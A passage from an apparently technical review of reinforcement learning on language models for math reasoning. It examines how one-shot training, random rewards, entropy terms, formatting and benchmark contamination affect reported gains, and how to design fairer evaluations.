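| Policy loss, weight decay, KL | 12.8 | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| All four | 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| All four, entropy term tripled | 12.8 | 73.6 | 15.4 |
| Policy loss, entropy | 12.8 | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Weight decay, KL | 12.8 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Weight decay, KL, entropy | 12.8 | 65.4 | 7.1 |
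| Entropy | 12.8 | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| All four | 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| All four | 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| All four | 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |

The first row is the right baseline for the others. With every loss term off, the model learns nothing, but it scores 39.8 percent, compared with the 36.0 percent reported for the downloaded model. The training software saves the weights at a higher numerical precision, and a saved copy of the untrained model scored 39.6 percent. Rounding therefore accounts for 3.6 points of the difference, or 18 problems.

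Against that baseline, the policy loss alone adds 32.0 points, and weight decay and the KL penalty together add nothing. This rules out *grokking* as an explanation for the late improvement. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and much later starts to do well on new data. This delayed improvement depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay. Here, adding weight decay and the KL penalty to the policy loss lowered the score by one point.

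The entropy term alone adds 23.6 points on MATH-500, about three quarters of what the policy loss adds, although it never uses the answer key. Together the two terms add 35.8 points, not the roughly 55 expected if their effects were separate, so the policy loss evidently provides most of the entropy term's gain as well. On AIME, the policy loss doubles the score, while the entropy term alone adds 1.3 points, less than half a problem.

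The training package verl includes an entropy term by default, so a control run with every reward set to zero still trains the model unless the researcher turns that term off. Such a "no reward" run can gain 20 points or more.

The last three rows change only the label. Correcting it from 12.8 to 12.7 makes no real difference. With the label 929725, the model never produces the rewarded answer, so every advantage is zero and the policy loss contributes nothing. As expected, the score of 64.4 is close to the 65.4 from training on the other loss terms alone. With the label 4, which the untrained model sometimes answers, the model learns to give that wrong answer consistently and scores only 57.0.

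The runs in these rows differ only in one number in the answer key, so they isolate the training signal unusually well. Of the 35.0 points gained with the original label, 24.6 appear even when the model can never earn a reward. The other 10.4 need a label that is at least nearly right. The model does respond to the content of the reward, since training on a wrong label it can learn gives worse results than training on a label it can never match.

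Wang and colleagues also added random errors to the labels of the full set by adding or subtracting small numbers and changing signs. With 60 percent of the labels wrong, the six-test average fell from 35.9 to 34.6. With 90 percent wrong, it fell to 31.2, below the 35.0 from the sail problem alone, even though about 120 correct labels remained. Because the changes were small, the model can still produce some of the wrong labels as answers, and some of these may do the same harm as the label 4.

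### What a format reward recovers

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues examined how much of the gain comes from formatting alone. They repeated the training with a format reward, given for any answer the checker could extract.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem, format reward | 65.4 | 8.8 | 22.1 | 29.2 |
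| Sail problem, correctness reward | 72.8 | 15.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, format reward | 65.0 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems, correctness reward | 73.6 | 17.1 | 32.4 | 35.9 |

With the sail problem, the format reward recovers 80 percent of the gain on MATH-500, leaving 7.4 points unexplained, and two thirds of the gain on the six-test average, leaving 5.8. The unexplained share is larger on AIME and on Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science problems. The full training set shows the same pattern, so format also accounts for much of the gain from ordinary RLVR on this model.

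The "format" problem here is that the untrained model often got stuck repeating itself and gave no answer, whereas Lyu's fixed extractor recovered answers that were present but unread. Wang and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, look for a correct answer anywhere in each response, boxed or not. This put the untrained model at 35.8 percent, almost the same as the 36.0 percent from the ordinary scoring program, so the model had not been writing correct answers outside the box. About 40 percent of its MATH-500 responses contained such repetition, against 20 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 2 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

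| Training step | Responses with a box (%) | Scoring program (%) | QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first 60 steps, while the model is learning to finish its answers. If all the correct answers at step 0 were in boxes, then 36.0/59.6 = 60 percent of the boxed answers were right. If the model had finished every response with that accuracy, it would have scored roughly 60 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, since a model is more likely to get stuck on hard problems. The ratio rises to 72 percent at step 60 and 79 percent at step 1,860, so the finished answers also became more accurate.

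The third check needs no training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem into the prompt as a worked example, with a solution the model had written. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 24.4 points to 75.4 percent, compared with a gain of 28.2 points from training on the problem. On three of the six tests, the model scored higher with the example than after training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 23.0 points on MATH-500 from the example, compared with 36.8 from training, but its average gain across the six tests was less than half the gain from training. The choice of example mattered, since four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code raised the larger model's MATH-500 score only to 59.2 percent.

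Wang and colleagues also trained the model on only the hardest step of the sail problem, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$". The model reached 30.0 percent on the six-test average, only 1.3 points above training on the full set with format reward and 5 points below training on the whole sail problem. The rest of the gain therefore did not come from practice at the step the model got wrong. Wang and colleagues think the full problem helps because its several steps give the model more ways of reasoning to explore.

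### Opposite pushes on entropy

The gain from the entropy term alone is hard to explain, partly because the opposite treatment also works. For a next-token distribution with probabilities $p_v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy term in Wang and colleagues' loss pushes the model to spread probability more evenly across its options, for example from 0.9 and 0.1 (an entropy of 0.33) towards 0.6 and 0.4 (an entropy of 0.67).

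Raising entropy improves accuracy only briefly. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 63.4 percent after 20 steps, but with further training its output became random and its accuracy fell to zero. Tianle Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, reproduced the gain with the original code, with accuracy rising from 39.8 to 63.8 percent. Wang also ruled out the evaluation temperature as the cause, since the model did better at temperature zero than at 0.6.

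In the same spring, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models to *lower* their entropy. They reasoned that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, so making it more confident should help. One method directly trains the model to be more confident in each token of its own responses to unlabelled problems. The others use low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these methods did about as well as GRPO with labelled answers.

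In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) minimized entropy while training on a single example. They also used the sail problem, but without its label, and trained for ten steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 53.0 to 78.8 percent on MATH-500. After about ten steps, its scores fell while its entropy kept decreasing. Results varied by up to a factor of two between seeds, and the published scores are peaks.

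| Model | Study | Untrained | Raising entropy | Lowering entropy | RL with 1,000 or more labelled problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Wang and colleagues | 36.0 | 63.4 | – | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang and colleagues | 51.0 | 57.2 | – | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Agarwal and colleagues | 43.8 | – | 67.2 to 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gao and colleagues | 53.0 | – | 78.8 | 78.6 |
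| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gao and colleagues | 77.0 | – | 76.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | 40.8 | 47.8 | – | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Agarwal and colleagues | 40.6 | – | 41.0 to 42.2 | 52.0 |

Both treatments may repair the same fault in the baseline model. Qwen2.5-Math often fails to finish its answers, and perhaps almost any short disturbance that stops this will raise its score. Alternatively, the two treatments may improve the model in different ways.

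Much of the evidence suggests that training repairs the format of the model's answers. The gains appear within 4 to 20 steps, too soon for a model to learn much mathematics from one problem. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising entropy gives about the same MATH-500 score as the format reward (63.4 against 65.4), and Wang and colleagues suspect that format is the reason. Lowering entropy does nothing for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already answers properly. It reduced the MATH-500 score of a Qwen model already trained with SimpleRL-Zoo from 76.8 to 73.0.

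There is also a plausible way for higher entropy to make the repair. Flattening a distribution doesn't by itself change which token is most likely, and at temperature zero the model always picks that token. The gain must therefore come from side effects on the shared weights. A model caught in a loop assigns its next token a probability close to one, so training for higher entropy may weaken loops more than it weakens ordinary reasoning. Nobody has shown this directly. If it is true, lowering entropy should make loops worse.

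Other results can't be explained by a single repair. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising entropy added only 6 points, while lowering it added between 23 and 27. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rarely repeats itself, but it gained 7 points from higher entropy. Gao and colleagues also found that entropy minimization and reinforcement learning change a model differently. Lowering entropy skewed its token scores towards a long tail of high values, and reinforcement learning reduced that skew. Models trained for low entropy did best at low sampling temperatures, and those trained with labels often did better at higher ones. Applying reinforcement learning after entropy minimization improved performance, while the reverse order made it worse.

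Most of the gain from higher entropy on the 1.5-billion-parameter model probably comes from repairing a faulty baseline. On the 7-billion-parameter model, lower entropy also seems to make already likely solutions more likely. The model still isn't learning new mathematics, since a single worked example in the prompt raised its score to 75.4 percent. Counting the finished answers before and after each treatment would help separate the two effects.

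Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain all of the gains. The ICML 2026 version of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains for a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. It describes the method as reshaping the model's probabilities rather than conventional learning. But a newly pretrained model may also be bad at finishing answers, so the gains could still come from fixing that problem.

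Agarwal and colleagues propose entropy minimization as a standard baseline for new training methods. It complements the random reward well because it needs no labels and, in Gao and colleagues' version, only ten steps. For example, in Agarwal and colleagues' Llama experiment, labelled reinforcement learning raised the model's MATH-500 score by 11.4 points and entropy minimization raised it by at most 1.6, so the labels clearly mattered there.

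### One example and data efficiency

Training on one example is a strong test of claims about datasets. If a paper credits a gain to 10,000 carefully chosen problems, and one ordinary problem produces the same gain, the other 9,999 contributed nothing that the test could detect. Wang and colleagues point out that their method saves no computation and may need more. By step 1,540, the model had written about 1.6 million responses to the sail problem, and they had first used a 500-step run on the full labelled set to find that problem.

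This result also does not show that more data is useless outside mathematics. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 32 and on 1,000 examples in medicine, physics and programming, which have less training data than mathematics. The table shows average scores before training and after training on 32 or 1,000 examples.

| Model | Medicine | Physics | Programming |
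|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.4 / 41.7 / 44.7 | 27.6 / 32.3 / 36.2 | 30.4 / 34.6 / 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.5 / 49.2 / 56.7 | 31.4 / 42.6 / 44.6 | 41.6 / 47.4 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.6 / 44.1 / 63.9 | 19.2 / 20.8 / 21.8 | 29.8 / 31.6 / 33.7 |

In all nine cases, 1,000 examples did better than 32, which gave between 35 and 85 percent of the larger set's gain. The shortfall was largest for Llama in medicine, where answers depend on facts that a model may not know. On MedBullets, one of the two medical tests, Llama's score rose from 40.5 percent to 56.9 with 32 examples and to 84.9 with 1,000. The training and test questions come from the same collections, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the material.

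The study also includes a control that trains on 10,000 common-sense questions and none from the subject being tested. This improved all three models in all three subjects. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base in physics, it raised the average to 31.6, almost as high as the 32.3 from 32 physics examples, so most of the benefit of those examples did not depend on their being about physics.

Liu, Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness of small training sets to entropy falling further than it does with 1,000 examples, as the model settles on a few ways of answering. To counter this, they add 384 selected common-sense questions and reward responses whose entropy pattern resembles the one on those questions. With these changes, training on the 32 examples beat training on the 1,000 in physics and programming on all three models. In medicine, it came close on the smallest Qwen model but stayed 6 and 17 points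 behind on the other two.

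## Choosing test problems and models on which the result could fail

A control run shows what caused a gain on one model and one test. Even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, so a gain there is weak evidence that a new method works in general. A more demanding study also uses problems whose answers the model can't have memorised, and a second model that improves under fewer kinds of training.

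### Testing for contamination

A researcher can test for contamination without seeing the training data by giving the model the first part of a test problem and checking whether it writes the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) applies this test to a MATH-500 problem that begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B instead wrote a question about divisors with five answer options.

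They cut each problem off at 40, 60 and 80 percent of its length, left out the chat template and had each model pick the most likely token at every step. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60 percent.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
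| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two AIME rows make the best comparison, because the contest has the same style every year and only the 2025 problems are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench is also newer than these models.

The last few words of a problem are often easy to guess. Llama-3.1-8B is older than both AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, yet when given the first 80 percent of each problem, it completed 10 percent of the problems in AIME 2025 and 5 percent of those in LiveMathBench. A researcher should therefore cut the problems off earlier, and also run the test on problems the model can't have seen, to find out how many it completes by guessing.

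A second measure is the percentage of cut-off problems for which the model's continuation contains the right final answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2 percent of the complete problems correctly and 53.6 percent when given only the first 60 percent of the text, so it kept about three quarters of its score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 43.6 to 15.0 percent, keeping about a third. It is a fairer comparison than the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 2.4 percent on the cut-off problems but only 1.6 percent on the complete ones in this set-up. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.0 percent from the full text and 43.4 percent from the first 40 percent of each problem.

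Chat templates and later training can hide the recall. With Qwen's template, the 53.6 percent fell to 20.2 percent. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, but the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8 percent. A low completion rate in an instruction-tuned model therefore doesn't rule out memorization, and the test should use the base model without a template.

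A high completion rate shows that the test problem was in the training data. It doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers depend on recall, since a model can have memorised a problem and still work out the answer. The completion test can also miss a problem that appeared in the training data in different words.

### A test with generated problems

To see what happens without contamination, the same researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them with random arithmetic operations. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

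$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.0004$$

A model almost never gets such a decimal exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it little to learn from. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer $a$, a correct answer $b$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

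In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8587 earns 0.50, and 8000 earns 0.47. The average reward can therefore rise because the model makes better estimates, as well as because it gets more answers exactly right.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on the other 300, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step ones. With correct rewards, its performance rose steadily, and its average reward exceeded the best that the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts per problem. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which the researchers attribute to learning the format, and none on the 10-step problems. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, though it never beat the untrained version's best of 16 attempts.

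The researchers conclude that random rewards raise MATH-500 scores by bringing out memorised answers, partly because clipping favours tokens that were already likely. Before training, the model assigned high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, but spread probability more widely across possible numbers in its 10-step arithmetic. But a model would also assign higher probabilities to the small whole numbers common in competition answers than to long decimals, whether or not it had memorised anything.

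The experiment is convincing evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can learn from correct rewards on fresh problems. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because the two setups differed in more than contamination. The model trained on arithmetic expressions instead of competition problems, and the correct reward gave partial credit. The habits that help on competition problems may also be of little use on arithmetic expressions. A cleaner comparison would train one model with spurious rewards and test it on old and new problems of similar difficulty.

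### Looking for recall inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) tests the same trained model on both contaminated and clean benchmarks. It compares the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards, using MATH-500 and Minerva Math as the contaminated benchmarks and LiveMathBench as the clean one. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

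They first measured *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. During training with incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose, so the model was getting worse at predicting the text around the answers. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high. In Llama and OLMo models trained the same way, both perplexities rose.

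To find where the change happened, they used *patching*: they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, where networks are thought to store facts, recovered the most. Recovery stayed high until layer 20 of 28, then dropped sharply. In Llama, patching recovered almost nothing at any layer.

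In the most direct experiment, the researchers put the original weights back into the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy fell from 98 to 86 percent on the leaked MATH-500 questions and from 88 to 72 percent on the leaked Minerva Math questions. It hardly changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the newly solved questions stayed at 70 percent whichever layers the researchers restored. But with only 100 problems and a small overall gain, there can't have been many such questions.

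The choice of leaked questions is a weak point. They were defined as questions the original model had got wrong, yet it answered 78 percent of the MATH-500 ones correctly in this experiment, presumably because the prompt or the sampling differed. Many of the "leaked" questions must therefore have been ones the model could often solve. Minerva Math is also a doubtful example of contamination. The researchers chose it because its scores changed so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete almost none of its problems when given the first 60 percent of each.

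A later test gives a rough idea of how much depends on this mechanism. A detector reads the activity in layer 19, and if it finds signs of recall, the software halves the activity of 50 neurons there. The detector responded to 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions and to none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With this intervention, the model got 19 of the 128 wrong. These results fit the memorisation account, but the model still answered 85 percent of the newly solved questions correctly. Either most of those answers don't depend on recall, or halving the activity of 50 neurons is not enough to stop it.

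The results for Qwen3-8B only partly match. It can complete MATH-500 problems, its score rises after training with incorrect labels, and correct answers emerge in its layers in a similar sequence. But training had less effect on its ability to complete problems, and patching showed no peak in the middle layers, which made it look more like Llama and OLMo.

### Objections to the contamination account

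Chen et al. argue that contamination can't explain the gains from random rewards, because their distilled Llama improved on MATH-500 while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well have seen the test, did not improve similarly. The Qwen result suggests that contamination alone is not enough. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because Chen et al. say that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 3.8 percent completion rate for Llama-3.1-8B, so it is unclear how contaminated the distilled model is.

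A stronger objection is that Mao and colleagues found gains in OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They caution that a template can't guarantee that a problem is absent from a huge training set. They also point out that applying a familiar procedure to new numbers is generalization, even if the model has seen many similar problems. Their results don't contradict the RandomCalculation results, since random rewards can help one model on one kind of arithmetic without helping another model on a different kind.

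It is well established that Qwen2.5 models saw many MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning, but it is still unknown how much of the gain from random rewards comes from this. Even so, according to Gupta and Joshi, the rival studies agree that any reward can look useful on a test that predates the model.

### The fit between model and task

*Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026) offers another explanation for why the surprising results appear on some models and tests but not others. It proposes that they depend on how good the model already is at the task, measured by its pass@k before training. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic.

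Qwen had a strong fit with mathematics, while Llama had a weak one. Both had a strong fit with the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Both had a weak fit with the other logic tests, including SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of puzzle.

The researchers trained the models on DeepScaleR for the mathematics tests and on easy SynLogic puzzles for the logic tests. Besides ordinary training, they tried random rewards, training on a single problem, and *negative-only* training, which uses only the wrong responses and makes them less likely. Positive-only training uses only the correct responses.

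| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 (strong fit) | Llama, Operation (strong fit) | Qwen, SynLogic (weak fit) | Llama, MATH-500 (weak fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 60.4 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 76.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 69.2 | 10.2 | 26.8 |
| One randomly chosen problem | 58.7 | 73.6 | 0.8 | 30.5 |
| Negative-only | 68.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 36.9 |
| Positive-only | 70.3 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 35.7 |

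On SynLogic, Qwen gained 41.1 points from training with correct rewards and nothing from training on a single problem or from negative-only training. On MATH-500, negative-only training gave Qwen 92 percent of the gain from ordinary training. A researcher who tested negative-only training only on Qwen and mathematics would have concluded that rewarding correct answers adds little.

Negative-only training probably fails on the puzzles because the model solves only 1.5 percent of them. Making a wrong answer less likely helps if the probability moves to a right answer, but here most of the other answers it could move to are also wrong.

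The pattern has exceptions. Random rewards added 8.7 points on SynLogic despite the weak fit, and negative-only training added 4.4 points to Llama's MATH-500 score, compared with 6.1 for correct rewards. The boundary between strong and weak fit is also unclear, because the paper gives no numerical cut-off. Before training, Qwen scored 45.2 percent on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks that the paper classes as a weak fit, but 27.2 percent on Operation, which it classes as a strong fit.

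In one of the single-problem results, the gain can't have come from the reward. For the logic tests, the researchers also trained Qwen on a puzzle chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues, but Qwen never solved it, so the reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps. Yet this run scored 69.2 percent on Operation, 42 points above the untrained model. The gain may reflect a low baseline or some other part of the set-up.

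A follow-up with two easier puzzles is more informative. Before training, Qwen solved one in 5 of 16 attempts and the other in 1 of 16. After a little training on either puzzle, the model solved it reliably and got better at other puzzles of the same type, but not at different types. In mathematics, training on a single algebra problem can raise scores across the whole subject. This difference is easier to explain if the model already knows the mathematics but doesn't know how to solve the puzzles.

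*Mirage or Method?* also uses Operation to argue against the contamination account. Neither model reproduced the rest of any Operation problem exactly, even when given the first 80 percent of its text, but random rewards still added 26.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama. Such gains therefore do not require contamination. Better formatting could explain much of Llama's gain, since a reward for format alone added 8.4 points. The format reward added 10.0 points for Qwen, so formatting could explain a smaller share of its gain.

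### Training every model for the test

A base model may do badly on a test simply because it has had little practice with that kind of question. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) deal with this by training every model on the test's own questions before comparing them. The models first learn the format through reinforcement learning on one labelled example, then train on the unlabelled test questions with TTRL's majority-vote reward.

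Wang and Heckel gave short extra training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models built from it, including SimpleRL-Zoo, LUFFY and Liu and colleagues' Oat-Zero. In the published results, the fine-tuned models beat the base model by an average of 27 points on MATH-500. After the extra training, that lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage on all the tests, which suggests that learning from a much stronger model's solutions added something the short training couldn't reproduce.

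A Llama-3.2-3B model with additional mathematical pretraining shows how large the effect can be.

| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after extra training | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero version | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The Oat-Zero model's score fell, probably in part because the published scores come from a different set-up. But most of the change comes from the base model. That model almost certainly could already do mathematics, since one labelled example and some unlabelled questions raised its score from 0.6 to 40.5 percent.

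Because Wang and Heckel trained on the test questions, they checked whether the models had merely adapted to those particular questions. They trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

The comparison tests whether the longer reinforcement learning recipe achieves more than a short one with almost no labels. It doesn't test whether reinforcement learning works, because the base model has now been through it too. If the lead disappears, that weakens a paper's claim that its dataset or reward taught a model to reason better. The comparison also doesn't rule out contamination, because majority voting could make memorised answers more reliable, and the model may already have seen the held-out half of an old test.

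For a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary evaluation. The method doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where correct answers can differ. It can also fail badly without the labelled example. On a test of medical diagnosis, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93 percent of its responses, because the reward required only agreement.

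### Problems unlike the training set

Many studies train on one part of a dataset and test on another. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some models directly on the test questions and answers to examine how much such a split can reveal. If a test measures how well learning carries over to unseen problems, these models should have a clear advantage.

With reinforcement learning, training on the test problems gave almost no advantage over training on the training problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 68.8 percent on MATH and reached 74.0 percent with either set. It reached 73.6 percent with only a tenth of the training problems. With supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, the same model scored 64.2 percent after training on the test problems and 23.6 percent after training on the training problems.

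Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these tests can no longer distinguish one reinforcement learning method from another. Perfect generalization would also produce a small gap, so the gap isn't a fault in itself. But it does mean that a separate test split from the same dataset is easy to pass. If a model improves equally on problems it trained on and problems it didn't, the split doesn't show whether the model has learned a broad skill or a habit that suits the dataset.

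They therefore tested models on increasingly unfamiliar problems. They pooled 44,785 problems from four datasets and used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the problems were in meaning. They trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster and tested on five sets of 80 problems, each further from that cluster than the last.

| Change in score | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
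|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

One problem out of 80 is worth 1.25 points, so the losses on the farthest set amount to two or three problems and could easily be chance. The steady decline in both models is more convincing. Its cause is less certain, because the pool includes medical exam questions as well as mathematics, so a distant set may differ in subject, difficulty and answer format at once.

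Another test changed a rule in each problem, for instance by redefining the order of arithmetic operations. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8 percent on standard MATH problems but 41.2 percent on the altered ones. In the example the researchers describe, it applied the usual rule instead of the new one. This shows that the trained model relies heavily on familiar rules, but without scores for the untrained model, it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning increased or reduced that reliance.

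Average scores can hide how a model's performance varies with problem difficulty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on five difficulty levels of MATH, and the models' average scores across all levels were nearly the same. But the models trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on both. A study that claims better reasoning should therefore report scores by difficulty.

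### Choosing the models and tests

A second model family is useful only if its pretraining data differ from the first's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a poor second model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because DeepSeek built it from that model. The second model must also be able to learn the task. Correct rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by only about 6 points, so if a new reward doesn't raise it, the reward may be useless or the model may learn little from any reward. OLMo2-7B is a better choice for mathematics because it improved clearly with correct rewards but not with spurious ones, and researchers can search its training data for the test problems.

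If the new method works on OLMo and a random-reward control does not, the gain doesn't depend on Qwen's habits or on what Qwen memorised. If the method works only on Qwen, the gain may still be real, but the paper's title and abstract should limit the claim to Qwen. Two model families can still share a weakness, such as having memorised the same competition problems, which are all over the internet.

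A test is new enough only if it is more recent than the base model, the problems used for reinforcement learning, and any other model that wrote some of the training data. AIME 2025 is new enough for Qwen2.5, but not for a model trained in 2026. The best comparison is between the new test and an older edition of the same contest. For example, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. If a method improves scores equally on both editions, memorised problems are unlikely to be the reason, but formatting or practice with that style of question still could be.

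This check can mislead if the test is too hard. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7 percent of LiveMathBench without extra training, so even a useful method might make no visible difference there. Before the extra training, the model should get a fair share of the problems right and a fair share wrong, and training with ordinary correct rewards should raise its score.

A researcher can set the difficulty of a generated task and make as many problems as the statistics require. Generating new problems rules out recall of a particular question and its answer, but not familiarity with the method, which the model may have seen used thousands of times in pretraining. Problems with whole-number answers are easier to use than those in RandomCalculation because they work with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which keeps the comparison with the main study simple. Including several difficulty levels is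 useful because a small gain from formatting can appear on short problems and disappear on longer ones. The task also needs its own random-reward run, because OLMo-2's gains show that fresh problems don't prevent spurious improvement.

These additions require very different amounts of compute. Adding a recent contest requires no new training, only evaluating saved models, so even a study with one graphics processor can include it. A second model family needs at least a main run and a random-reward run of its own. If the budget doesn't cover those runs, a smaller OLMo or Llama model is a better choice than another size of Qwen, which would probably share the first model's training data and tendencies.

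## Counting seeds, questions and checkpoints

A reported gain can be mostly luck even if the study scored its models fairly, included a random-reward control and tested on new problems. Four things could turn out differently by chance if the researchers repeated the whole study.

| Source of chance | What differs on a repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The test contains other problems of the same kind | More problems |
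| Sampling | The same model writes different responses | More responses per problem |
| Training seed | The same recipe produces a different model | More training runs |
| Checkpoint | A different saved copy of the model scores highest | Fixing the step in advance |

The word *seed* can be misleading because researchers use it for the random numbers in both training and testing. Testing one trained model 64 times gives a precise score for that model, but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

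### Thirty problems

AIME has 30 problems, so two lucky answers raise a score by 6.7 percentage points, as much as many papers claim for a new method.

Researchers usually respond by sampling many answers to each problem and averaging. This removes only part of the error. Suppose a test has $N$ problems drawn at random from a large pool, the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and it answers each problem $K$ times. The variance of its score is

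$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NK}$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from sampling. Increasing $K$ reduces only the second.

A hypothetical model solves 6 of the 30 problems 90 percent of the time, another 6 half the time, and the remaining 18 just 10 percent of the time. Its average score is 34 percent. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

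| Responses per problem | From sampling | From the choice of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
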